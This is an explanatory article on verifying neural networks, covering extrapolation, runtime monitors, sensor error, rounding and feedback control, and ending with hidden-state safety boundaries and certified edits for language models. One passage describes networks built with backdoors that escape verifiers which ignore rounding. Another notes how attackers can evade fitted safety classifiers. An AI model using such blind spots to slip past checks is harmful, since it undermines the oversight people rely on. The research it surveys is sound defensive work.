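Far from the training data, a ReLU network extrapolates linearly. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) explains that the network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and is affine on each. A straight path that leaves a convex region can never return to it. So if one input keeps growing while the others stay fixed, the path eventually enters a region it never leaves, where the output is a single affine function.

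Suppose a network learns the stopping distance v²/10 from speeds up to 20 metres per second, and its last linear piece joins the correct values at 15 and 20, with a slope of 3.5. At 30 metres per second the network predicts 75 metres when the car needs 90, and at 60 it predicts 180 when the car needs 360.

A classification network usually turns its scores into probabilities with softmax, a formula that depends on the differences between scores. If one score grows as 2x and the other as x, the probability of the first class is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which exceeds 0.9999 at x = 10. The network can therefore become almost certain just because the input is extreme. Ulmer and Cinà prove that, under mild conditions, this confidence settles at a fixed level as an input value grows. The same holds for three other common measures of uncertainty, including ones that compare the answers of several networks.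 None of these measures keeps rising as the input moves away from the training data, so they cannot reliably identify unfamiliar inputs.

Unfamiliar inputs can cause this problem without being extreme. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained networks to read handwritten digits and then showed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. The networks classified about 4,000 of them as digits with a probability of at least 0.95. Dividing the scores by 3 before applying softmax, and rejecting any answer with a probability below 0.6, filtered out many of the clothing pictures while keeping most of the digits. But Cheng et al. warn that one set of clothing pictures is a poor basis for designing a detector, because a system in use may receive many other kinds of unfamiliar input.

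### Drawing the region from the data

Another way to link the region to the data is to build the polyhedron from the training examples. Cheng, Huang and colleagues did this in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) for an Audi network that takes a camera image and computes the next point a car should drive to. They wanted to show that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

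Inequalities on pixels cannot practically describe such a bend, and if the region contains every possible image, a verifier always returns counterexamples that look nothing like a road. Cheng, Huang and colleagues therefore moved the region from the input to a layer near the network's output:

1. Run all the training images through the network and record the values of the units in the chosen layer.
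2. Enclose the recorded values in a polyhedron.
3. Train a small extra network to recognise from these values whether the road bends to the right.
4. Use a mixed-integer linear program to search the polyhedron for values that the extra network classifies as a right-hand bend and that lead to steering far to the left.

If the search proves that no such values exist, the result holds for every image whose inner values fall in the polyhedron, including images that are not in the training set. The verifier has to analyse only the last few layers.

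The simplest polyhedron is a box defined by the lowest and highest value of each unit. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that boxes were often too loose, so they also recorded the lowest and highest difference between neighbouring units. For example, if two neighbouring units both range from 0 to 1 but are always nearly equal in training, the box includes the combination 0 and 1, which never occurred. The limits on their difference exclude it. Each of these limits is a half-space defined by an inequality in two units, just as d ≤ 2v is an inequality in two inputs. Five units need ten inequalities for the ranges and eight more for the differences.

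Using data from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on, and suspected that a limitation of the network itself was the reason. Some conditions were also hard to recognise from the network's inner values. The extra network did little better than chance at detecting vehicles in adjacent lanes, probably because the main network had already discarded that information.

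The proof also depends on the extra network. If that network fails to recognise a right-hand bend, the proof does not cover that image. If 2% of images are right-hand bends that the network misses, the guarantee holds for at most 98% of images. The result also bounds the output rather than the error.

### Checking the condition during operation

A new image can produce inner values outside the polyhedron, where the proof does not apply. Cheng, Huang and colleagues add a runtime monitor that checks the inequalities for each image and warns when one fails. The check takes little computation because it only compares a few numbers with their recorded limits.

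In the car-following model, the second unit's input, s − 40, is never above 0 for examples with s ≤ 40. A monitor that recorded this limit would warn at every input where the model is wrong, and the error is provably zero wherever the monitor gives no warning. But the warnings would come in the most dangerous ninth of the critical region, where the car would need another method for setting its braking force.

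The warning must also come in time. If a camera system processes ten images per second and the closing speed is 30 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 3 metres between images.

If the verifier can prove the property over a loose polyhedron, the extra space doesn't weaken the proof, but a monitor that used the same polyhedron to detect unfamiliar inputs would miss many of them. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe several tighter monitors. One groups the training values into clusters and draws a separate box around each, so the accepted set is a union of polytopes. Another stores every on/off pattern that occurred in a layer during training and warns about any new pattern, or only about those that differ from every stored pattern in more than a few units.

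### Guarantees that depend on how inputs are sampled

A probabilistic guarantee, unlike a worst-case bound, depends on the distribution of the inputs. In every row of this table, the car-following model's worst error in the triangle is 2 metres, but the chance of an error above 1 metre varies widely.

| Inputs spread evenly over | Chance of an error above 1 metre |
|---|---|
| The part of the triangle where s ≤ 40 | 0% |
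| The full rectangle of gaps and speeds | 0.8% |
| The critical triangle | 2.8% |
| The part of the triangle where s ≥ 40 | 25% |

Random testing gives guarantees of this kind. Suppose the model makes no errors on 20 random points from the triangle. Solving (1 − r)^20 = 0.05 gives r = 13.9%, so an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the model is wrong on at most 13.9% of the triangle. Lowering that share to 0.1% would take about 3,000 points without an error. Neither result limits how large the errors can be.

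A verifier can remove the sampling uncertainty if the engineer specifies the input distribution. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution and divides the input space into boxes. Bound propagation proves some boxes entirely safe and others entirely unsafe. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower limit on the chance of a safe output, and one minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper limit.

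For one ACAS Xu network, this method proved in 47 seconds that the probability of a safe output was between 98.5% and 100%. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the bounds were 8 to 65 percentage points apart because many boxes remained undecided. The bounds hold only for the assumed distribution.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) builds an unsafe region directly from recorded failures, without assuming the shape of the distribution. A person watches a robot and stops it when its behaviour becomes unsafe. A new state counts as suspect if it is close enough to a recorded failure compared with every recorded safe state. With squared distances, each comparison defines a half-space. For example, the points (d, v) at least as close to a failure at (10, 30) as to a safe state at (50, 20) satisfy 4d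 − v ≤ 95. The half-spaces for each failure intersect to form a polyhedron, and the unsafe region is the union of these polyhedra.

The method sets the limit for "close enough" by scoring each failure on how much it resembles the others and ranking the scores. If the next failure comes from the same distribution as 25 recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of 26 ranks. Setting the limit at the 21st score then catches the next failure with a probability of at least 21/26, or about 81%. This figure is an average over repeated data collection, so the probability for a particular set of 25 failures may be higher or lower.

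In a simulated test, a drone crashed into obstacles in 52% of its original flights. A warning system was then built from 25 crashes, with a guaranteed miss rate of at most 20%. With this system, none of 50 new flights ended in a collision. The number of recorded failures limits how strong the guarantee can be. With 25 failures, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8%. A limit of 0.1% would require 999 failures, which a reliable robot may take a very long time to produce.

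## What does a verified bound leave unpromised?

The proof in the car-following example shows that the output of the model g is within 2 metres of the reference f everywhere in the critical triangle. It applies only to one fixed set of weights, one triangle and one formula. If retraining changed the model's weight of −0.1 to −0.2, the worst error would double to 4 metres. The old proof would still be correct, but it would not apply to the retrained model used in the cars.

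The statement also doesn't cover the sensors that supply d and v, the chip that runs the model, or the brakes that act on its output. An engineer needs further arguments about all of these to conclude that the car is safe.

### Readings instead of true states

The reference f depends on the true gap and speed, but the model receives sensor readings. Suppose the readings can be off by up to 2 metres for the gap and 1 metre per second for the closing speed. Then s = 2v − d, calculated from those readings, can be off by up to 2 × 1 + 2 = 4.

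A true state with s = 1 is critical, but its reading may have s = −3, which is outside the triangle. The engineer therefore has to verify every reading with s ≥ −4, which means replacing d ≤ 2v with d ≤ 2v + 4. The other constraints can stay the same if the car's software replaces any gap below 0 with 0 and any closing speed above 30 with 30. The model and the reference are both 0 in the added strip, so the 2-metre bound still holds at every reading.

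The bound against the true state is weaker. If x is the true state and x′ the reading,

|g(x′) − f(x)| ≤ |g(x′) − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ 2 + 4 = 6 metres.

The exact worst error is 5.6 metres, which occurs when the true state is (0, 30) and the reading is (2, 29), where the model outputs 54.4 metres instead of 60. The model's own error at that reading is 1.6 metres, not 2, so the sum of 6 metres is slightly too high. A verifier can find the 5.6 metres directly if the engineer adds the two measurement errors as extra inputs with their own limits.

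Retraining can remove only part of this error. A reading with s = 30 can come from a true state with s = 26 or s = 34, so any model must be wrong by at least 4 metres in one of these cases. A dirty or damaged sensor can also exceed the assumed error limits.

### Measurement error in a safety condition

A controller can allow for measurement error by acting more cautiously, and Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) calculate how much more caution it needs in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*. They start from a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The controller must limit how fast h falls, and the allowed rate shrinks to zero as h approaches zero, so h never becomes negative.

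In the car-following example, h could be d − 2v, the number of metres by which the gap exceeds two seconds' travel. Suppose the rule lets h fall by at most h metres per second. At a gap of 26 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, h is 6. Closing lowers h by 10 metres per second, and braking at u metres per second squared raises it by 2u metres per second, so the rule requires 2u − 10 ≥ −6, or u ≥ 2.

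With the sensor errors above, the true gap could be 24 metres and the true closing speed 11. Then h is only 2, and the rule requires u ≥ 4.5. The sensor readings don't determine which state is true, so the controller has to brake at 4.5.

Dean and colleagues calculate this extra margin by multiplying the largest possible error by Lipschitz constants of the terms in the rule. If the effect of a command depends on the state, the margin also grows with the size of the command. A large enough error can then leave no command that satisfies the rule. Their analysis gives an error limit for each state small enough to avoid this. An engineer could use that limit as the permitted error ε when verifying a perception network.

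Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway. When the measured pitch angle was off by a constant 0.2, the Segway left the safe set under an ordinary barrier controller but stayed inside under the robust one. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 labelled camera images estimated the Segway's position and angle. But they assumed that the model's error would not exceed 0.2, and it reached 0.201 during the robust controller's run. They also estimated the Lipschitz constants from a grid of samples, so the simulation illustrates the method without proving that the Segway is safe.

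### The wrong region, reference or tolerance

A verifier takes the specification as given, so it cannot detect dangerous inputs that the specification leaves out. For example, the two-second triangle excludes some gaps that are too short to stop in, such as 80 metres at a closing speed of 30 metres per second.

The reference f can also be wrong, because its formula assumes that neither vehicle changes speed. At a gap of 40 metres and a closing speed of 15 metres per second, f is 0. If the vehicle ahead then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, one second later the gap is 22 metres, the closing speed is 21 metres per second and f is 20. A model that matched f perfectly would have given no warning before the braking began.

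A verified bound places almost no limit on the model's error outside the region. Adding the term 100·max(0, d − 2v) to g would leave every output in the triangle unchanged. But at a gap of 61 metres and a closing speed of 30, just outside the triangle, the model would then report a shortfall of 100 metres when the correct answer is 0. Lipschitz constants for the model and the reference together limit how quickly the error can grow beyond the boundary, but the added term would make the model's constant very large.

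Whether a tolerance of 2 metres is tight enough depends on how the car uses the output. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) start with the safety of the whole system and derive what the network must do to ensure it. In their case study, a network estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images, and a controller uses the estimates to steer.

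One analysis models the controller and the aircraft's motion with a finite number of states, leaving out the camera and the network. It first checks that this part is safe when every estimate is correct. It then traces back from the states in which the aircraft has left the taxiway and rules out the sequences of estimates that could lead there. This produces the weakest assumption, which permits every sequence of estimates that keeps the aircraft on the taxiway. The assumption can allow one bad estimate but forbid several in a row, which a single error bound cannot do.

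Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the camera and network satisfy the assumption, because the network is complex and no one can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. They propose using the assumption as a runtime monitor instead. The monitor usually has only the estimates, not the aircraft's true position, so it may also reject some sequences that would have been safe.

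A correct specification can still change when someone translates it for the verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* gives the example of a yes-or-no input stored as 1 or 0. Listing the permitted values separately makes verification much slower as their number grows, so users commonly allow everything from 0 to 1. If the car-following model had an input for whether the road was wet, the verifier could return a counterexample with that input set to 0.4. As with any region drawn too large, the simplification is safe but can make the verification of a true claim fail.

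### Rounding

Many verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but deployed networks usually calculate with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. The difference is normally tiny, but with unusual weights it can push the network's output outside a proved bound.

Suppose someone replaced the first term of the car-following model, max(0, s), with max(0, s + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000. In exact arithmetic, the two are equal throughout the triangle, so the 2-metre proof still holds. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so the computer rounds. At d = 1 and v = 30, the correct answer is 59 metres, but the computed output depends on the order of the additions.

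| Calculation | First term | Model output (m) | Error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 59 | 57.1 | 1.9 too low |
| 32-bit, starting with 2v − d | 56 | 54.1 | 4.9 too low |
| 32-bit, starting with 2v + 100,000,000 | 64 | 62.1 | 3.1 too high |

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such weights, but an attacker could choose them. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes work by Zombori and colleagues, who built networks with backdoors that a verifier cannot detect if it ignores rounding. It also reports that Jia and Rinard developed a way to search for floating-point inputs that violate a property proved for real numbers.

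The ONNX file that stores the network does not specify the order of calculation, so the order can vary. Parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order, and software libraries may choose different algorithms for the same layer or merge layers to save time. A proof about floating-point results therefore has to fix the order or cover every order that could occur.

If an engineer can show that rounding changes the output by at most 0.01 metres, adding that amount to the bound is enough. The engineer can also store the network's weights and values as integers, since integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as the numbers don't overflow. This requires different verification methods, and the conversion changes the network slightly. General-purpose software verifiers could in principle analyse the code that actually runs, but they scale poorly to programs as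 large as neural networks.

VNN-LIB 2.0 at least makes the assumption of exact arithmetic visible, since a user has to choose the type `real` to let the verifier ignore rounding. Roy and colleagues included this option because many verifiers work only with real numbers. They also point out that ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute, so the meaning of a query about rounded numbers still depends on someone supplying that definition.

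### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers make mistakes too, such as the 19 NNV proofs that counted as wrong in the 2025 competition. The cause can be a bug or the verifier's own rounding. A user can check a counterexample but not a bare answer of "proved", so some verifiers produce a proof certificate, a record of the reasoning that a much simpler program can check. In the car-following example, an error above 2 metres in the part of the triangle with s ≥ 40 would require 2v − d > 60. Multiplying v ≤ 30 by 2 and −d ≤ 0 by 1, then adding, gives 2v − d ≤ 60, a contradiction. The certificate for this part needs just the multipliers 2 and 1, and the checker only has to repeat the arithmetic. When a verifier has split a problem into many parts, the certificate needs a contradiction for each part.

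The verifier Marabou produces certificates, but its built-in checker also uses floating-point arithmetic. Researchers wrote another checker in Imandra, a language that supports formal proofs about programs. This checker uses exact arithmetic but runs more slowly. As of early 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* did not list α,β-CROWN, the competition's winner, among the tools that produce certificates. A certificate also doesn't close the gap between real-number arithmetic and the deployed network, because it shows only that the verifier's answer is correct for the problem it was given.

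### Errors that build up in a feedback loop

When a model controls a machine, its output affects its next input, so small errors can accumulate. Suppose a controller corrects a car's distance from the centre of its lane once per step, and errors in the network's commands can push the car up to 0.1 metres further away at each step. If the controller removes half of the distance at every step, a car that starts in the centre never strays more than 0.2 metres. If it removes only a tenth, the limit is 1 metre. If it removes nothing, the car can be 10 metres off after 100 steps. The error bound is the same in all three cases, so it is not enough to determine whether the car stays in its lane.

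A common solution is to treat the network's error as a disturbance. Suppose a network imitates a trusted controller, and its command never differs from the controller's by more than γ. The machine then behaves as if the trusted controller were running while a disturbance changed its commands by up to γ. Control engineers have well-established methods for designing controllers that tolerate a limited disturbance.

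*Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2022) applies this idea to linear systems whose exact behaviour is uncertain and can change over time. It computes the network's worst error with a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). If this error is small enough, the system is certain to enter a set around its target and stay there, as the car stays within 0.2 metres of the centre in the first case above. The engineer can adjust the size of this set, but a smaller set requires a more accurate network.

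### Replacing an optimising controller

In *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022) apply the method to networks that replace model predictive control, the slow controller from the first section that optimises a plan several steps ahead before every command.

Schwan and colleagues' example is a power converter that regulates a voltage. The controller receives the current and voltage and sets the duty cycle, the fraction of time that a switch is on. They designed a predictive controller that tolerates disturbances of up to 0.1 in the duty cycle, then trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units to imitate it. The network's worst-case error, computed with a MILP, was 0.073. Since this is below 0.1, the network keeps the current and voltage within their limits and brings them close to the target from any state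 in which the original controller's optimisation problem has a solution.

The disturbance argument cannot guarantee that the converter settles exactly at the target, because errors of up to 0.073 could keep pushing the state away. Schwan and colleagues therefore switch to a simple linear formula once the state is close enough to the target.

Another test does not require the original controller to tolerate disturbances. The original controller assigns each state a cost, which is lowest at the target. If the network's command reduces this cost at every step, the system approaches the target. Checking this requires solving a mixed-integer quadratic program, which is generally harder than solving a MILP. Another network, which imitated a controller with no built-in tolerance, had a worst-case error of 0.24, but the test still proved that the converter was stable near its target. A large worst-case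 error therefore does not always make a loop unstable, because the effect depends on where the error occurs and on its direction.

The exact set of starting states covered by this second proof is unknown. Schwan and colleagues calculated outer and inner limits, but the inner one was very conservative. They ran this second controller on a real converter, where each calculation took at most 27.5 microseconds and the output settled in 2.33 milliseconds. They did not test the network with the proved error of 0.073 on hardware. Both proofs use a linear model of the converter, so they apply to the real device only as far as that model is accurate.

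### Joining the network to the physics

Many tools for verifying feedback loops calculate every state that a system can reach within a fixed time, often a few seconds. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, object that the safety of a car's cruise control should not depend on the length of the trip. Their method has no time limit:

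1. Write a rule that states which actions are allowed in each state. In their cruise-control example, full braking is always allowed, but other actions are allowed only under certain conditions on the gap and speed.
2. Use a theorem prover to show that any controller that follows the rule avoids a collision. This proof also identifies an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves while it follows the rule.
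3. Use a network verifier to show that the network chooses an allowed action in every state of the invariant.

If all these steps succeed, every action keeps the system inside the invariant, so it remains safe however long it runs.

The conditions in the rule are usually curved, like the stopping-distance limit in the car-following example. Teuber and colleagues enclose the curves with linear constraints and pass the simpler problem to an ordinary network verifier. They then check any counterexamples against the exact curves.

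Teuber and colleagues applied the method to neural networks that advise an aircraft to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft in level flight. Each network has 270 ReLU units. For two of the eight possible previous advisories, they proved that the new advice never leads to a near collision from a state in the invariant. For the other six, they found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe inputs. In one case, the system had advised the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then reversed its advice and caused a near collision six seconds later.

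The two successful proofs do not cover "clear of conflict" advice, and Teuber and colleagues found unsafe advice even for these two possibilities when the other aircraft was climbing or descending. In another test, an airship controller performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space, because rare wind patterns could cause it to fail.

### What aviation regulators ask for

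Even a proof about the whole loop would cover only part of what aviation regulators want to know. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its machine learning guidance on learning assurance, explainability and an ethics-based assessment. Learning assurance means evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and a verified error bound could be part of that evidence. But the bound does not show whether a pilot will understand the system's advice quickly enough to act on it.

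These demands are becoming formal rules. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the specifications cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA plans a second proposal to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

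EASA (2026) describes its approach as "human-centred, risk-based and life-cycle oriented". The life cycle matters for verified bounds because a proof applies to one fixed model. An operator who retrains the model needs a new proof and new evidence that the region and reference are still appropriate.

In June 2026, EASA released a proposed update to its guidance that also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. If an input outside the verified region produces a bad output, a pilot in the cockpit may notice it, but a system without a pilot there needs another way to detect it.

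## Can such regions be drawn for image and language models?

The car-following region is a triangle because the danger depends on two numbers that the model receives directly. A camera-based model receives thousands of pixel values, and no short list of linear inequalities on them defines the images in which a pedestrian is ahead. A language model receives text, and dangerous requests are no easier to define this way.

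Such regions are hard to draw for images partly because polyhedra are convex. A photograph of a dark figure against a light wall and the same photograph with every brightness reversed both show a pedestrian, but the point halfway between them is a uniformly grey image. Any polyhedron that contains both photographs therefore also contains the grey image, which shows no pedestrian. A union of polyhedra could leave out the grey image, but it would need pieces for every pose, background and kind of lighting.

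Defining a pedestrian as something with legs, arms, a torso and a head doesn't help either, because someone still has to define a leg in terms of pixels. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls this the grounding problem.

### Regions built from images

Verifiers often work on a region that contains one image and every image whose pixels differ from it by at most a small amount. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, object that if such a region is large enough to include a night-time version of a daytime image, it also includes images that no camera could produce. They instead use the line segment between two images from the same simulated camera position, one in clear weather and one in, say, fog:

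x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_fog − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1.

A line segment is a polytope, and the verifier has only one unknown, s, which sets the position along the segment, however many pixels the image has. Ghalan and colleagues divided the range of s into 16 parts and applied bound propagation to steering networks with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLU units.

They measure error against the network's own output on the clear image, so the bound limits how far fog can change the steering, but not how wrong the steering is. They averaged this change over 133 camera positions along a road and compared it with the change that would take the car out of its lane. For a network trained only in clear weather, the average was 69% of that limit in full fog but 101% at s = 0.41, so the network would have passed a check of full fog alone. It left its lane on every simulated lap, but those laps used full fog,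 where the average was within the limit, so the peak at s = 0.41 doesn't explain the failures. A blend of a clear and a foggy image may also differ from real light fog.

Another approach is to describe the region in a simulator's settings, where a pedestrian is an object with known properties. *CAMUS* (2019) proposed this, and Yang and Rinard's road-camera experiment used the same idea. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, applied it to emergency braking. A small network renders a 32-by-32 colour image from the car's distance and speed and from conditions such as the lighting, so the region is a box over a few physical quantities. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. After 550 hours on a graphics processor, they had proved 4,677 cells safe, found failures in 3,498 and left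 1,825 unsettled, nearly all of which they had not yet analysed. The proofs cover the renderer's images. The renderer was trained on images from a simulator, and no proof connects those to a real camera.

The choice of perception network greatly affected how long verification took. In about 10 hours of computing, Akinwande and colleagues verified 120 cells with a convolutional network but only 55 with a similar-sized network that used attention, the central operation in language models. A larger attention network estimated distances more than twice as accurately, but they verified only 10 cells with it.

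The concept can also be defined by a second trained network, which *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls a specification network. If it is a ReLU network, the images it classifies as showing a pedestrian form a union of polyhedra, usually far too many to list. The paper suggests that regulators could supply such networks as references. But as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges, the guarantee is only as good as the specification network. For example, if that network fails to recognise people in wheelchairs, the proof does not cover them.

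### The Safety Polytope

Half-spaces may work better in an inner layer, where the network has already turned its input into features. Cheng and colleagues drew polyhedra in such a layer of Audi's driving network. In language models, there is evidence that many concepts correspond roughly to directions in the hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer computes from the text so far. So a flat boundary may separate dangerous text from harmless text.

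Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, use this idea in a method called the Safety Polytope. A learned feature map g converts the hidden state h into features z = g(h). The method then checks K half-spaces,

φₖ·z ≤ ξₖ, for k = 1, …, K,

and counts the state as safe only if it satisfies all of them. Training fits the feature map, the coefficients φₖ and the limits ξₖ to examples labelled safe or unsafe. It penalises safe examples that fail any constraint and unsafe examples that fail none, with a margin in both cases. The language model's own weights stay the same.

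Suppose one feature measures violence and another measures privacy violations, each with a limit of 0.5. A state with features (0.2, 0.9) would be unsafe because it exceeds the privacy limit. The polytope here is the safe set, unlike the car-following triangle, which is the dangerous region. This suits harms that have little in common, since each half-space can exclude a different kind. If a state falls outside the polytope, the method can replace it with the nearest state inside and continue generating text from there.

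Chen and colleagues tested the method with 1 to 60 half-spaces on BeaverTails, a dataset that sorts harmful answers into 14 categories. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results of these tests, in which accuracy levelled off at about 30 to 40 half-spaces and protection against attacks at about 20 to 30. Individual half-spaces came to specialise in different harms, even though the training labels did not include the categories. The method also withstood attacks from the HarmBench test suite and preserved the model's performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

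### Fewer half-spaces and other shapes

Uehara and colleagues found that a better feature map greatly reduces the number of half-spaces. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts the hidden state into 16,384 features, most of them zero, and can approximately reconstruct the hidden state from them. They clustered the unsafe examples and aimed the initial half-spaces at those clusters, using a separate classifier for each harm.

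On Qwen3.5-9B, two half-spaces worked best in 12 of the 14 categories. One category needed three, and one had no result. Accuracy ranged from 94.9% to 99.0%. On the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, using fewer half-spaces sometimes reduced accuracy. In the child abuse category, accuracy fell from 93.1% with five half-spaces and random starting directions to 83.3% with two half-spaces and the new method.

Uehara and colleagues also replaced the half-spaces with cylinders and with cones, which enclose unsafe states within a learned angle of an axis. The table compares single classifiers for all 14 categories on Qwen3.5-9B, each with 36 constraints.

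| Shape | Accuracy | Unsafe states missed | Safe states flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-spaces | 94.0% | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| Cylinders | 95.0% | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Cones, trained in three phases | 95.3% | 6.8% | 2.6% |

The half-spaces had the lowest accuracy but missed the fewest unsafe states. They still missed about 760, or 5.2% of the unsafe states, which made up half of the 29,414 test states.

In a test on 482 prompts, adding the half-spaces to Qwen2-1.5B raised the share of harmful prompts it blocked from 82.4% with no added defence to 84.1%, but lowered the share of helpful prompts it allowed from 96.5% to 89.3%. The check took 0.18 milliseconds, compared with about 59 for a separate safety model.

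*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the half-spaces with curved boundaries and treats them as control barrier functions, like those that keep a robot inside a safe set. It computes the correction to the hidden state with a formula, which makes this step 58 to 79 times faster than in the Safety Polytope.

### Fitted boundaries carry no proof about danger

All these boundaries are fitted to labelled examples. A program can check exactly whether a hidden state satisfies the half-space constraints, but there is no proof that every dangerous request produces a state on the unsafe side. The accuracy figures apply to the test examples. In the classification tests by Uehara and colleagues, these were all in English and came from the same dataset as the training examples. Uehara and colleagues did not test the new classifiers against deliberate attacks.

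The labels are also imprecise. Tran and colleagues label every hidden state in an unsafe answer "unsafe", including states from a harmless opening sentence. They say their guarantees are conditional on the learned boundaries "capturing the intended safety property".

A separate set of calibration examples could give a probabilistic limit on the miss rate, as it did for the drone crashes, but an attacker can look for requests unlike those examples.

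### Certified edits

Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, prove what happens when someone changes a network to remove a skill. Researchers usually make such a change and then test whether the skill has gone. Uddin and colleagues use four definitions:

- A claim specifies an output, a box of inputs and a sign. It is true if the output is positive at every input in the box or, for the opposite sign, if it is never positive there.
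- A certificate is a proof that no input in the box violates the claim.
- An edit changes the network's weights but not its shape. For example, it can switch off units, remove a connection or shift the units' constants.
- The certified radius is the largest distance by which the box can grow on every side, within the allowed inputs, while the claim stays true.

An edit removes skill A if A's output is positive throughout the box before the edit and never positive afterwards. It preserves skill B if the claims about B remain true.

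Suppose the car-following model had its fault, 0.1·max(0, s − 40), as a separate output. In the box with d from 0 to 5 and v from 25 to 30, s is at least 45, so this output is at least 0.5. Switching off the unit max(0, s − 40) makes the output 0 everywhere, which certifies that the fault is removed.

Uddin and colleagues used an exact logic solver for the smaller networks. They switched to bound propagation for a standard transformer, the usual design for language models, because it uses exponentials and division, which the solver's linear arithmetic cannot express. The table shows three of their networks. A transformer's width is how many numbers represent each token, which is a word or part of one.

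| Network | Method | Dimensions varied | Removal radius | Preservation radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, 16 hidden units | Exact | 2 | At least 0.6 | 0.0996 |
| Simplified transformer, width 8 | Exact | 48 | 0.0156 | 0.0125 |
| Standard transformer, 2 layers, width 64 | Bound propagation | 448 | 0.0091 | 0.0079 and 0.0098 |

The proof for the simplified transformer covers every possible sequence of six tokens, plus small changes to the numbers that represent them. Uddin and colleagues let each position hold any weighted mixture of the tokens. These mixtures form a polytope that contains every real sequence, so linear constraints can describe all prompts of a fixed length, but these constraints do not separate dangerous prompts from harmless ones. The proof also exceeded its five-minute limit when the width of a one-head version was increased from 8 to 12.

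For the standard transformer, swapping one token for another moves the representation by at least 2.94, about 324 times the removal radius.

Uddin and colleagues also prove that no fixed procedure that only observes a network's outputs on finitely many inputs can certify removal. Any such procedure that approves at least one successful edit also approves an edit that leaves the skill in part of the box. This also happened in ordinary training, where the edits to 3 of 160 small networks passed a full grid of tests and 1,000 random ones, but the solver found an input where the skill remained.

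| | Safety Polytope and its successor | Certified edits |
|---|---|---|
| What the work establishes | Measured accuracy in separating safe from unsafe text | Proof that one skill is absent and another present |
| Set covered | A sample of labelled examples | Every input in a continuous region |
| Largest model in the results above | About 9 billion parameters | 2-layer transformer of width 64 |
| What defines the behaviour | Labels | An exact rule |

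The exact rules are simple, such as checking whether a text contains more opening than closing quotation marks. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that real harmful capabilities may have no such rule.

### What a bound on a large model would need

A verified bound on a large language model would need a region that contains all the relevant requests. A 20-word request with five alternatives for each word has about 95 trillion versions, not counting changes to word order or length. A polytope of mixtures could cover them all, but it would also contain inputs that correspond to no text, and any phrasing outside it would go unchecked.

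If the model should refuse every request in the region, an output bound is enough, such as a proof that the probability of refusal never falls below 99%. An error bound also needs a reference function. A formula might serve for questions about the correct dose of a medicine, but no formula gives the correct answer to an open-ended question. A specification network could be used instead, and the proof would then limit how much the model can disagree with that network.

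The verifier would also have to handle far larger models. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem", and the best tool often failed to settle questions about vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. A nine-billion-parameter model is over 100,000 times larger. A language model also generates one token at a time and adds each to its input, so a bound on a 500-token answer would have to cover 500 calculations, each depending on the tokens before it.

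Verifying only the last few layers, as Cheng and colleagues did for driving, would make the problem smaller, but someone would still have to show which requests lead to the hidden states the proof covers.
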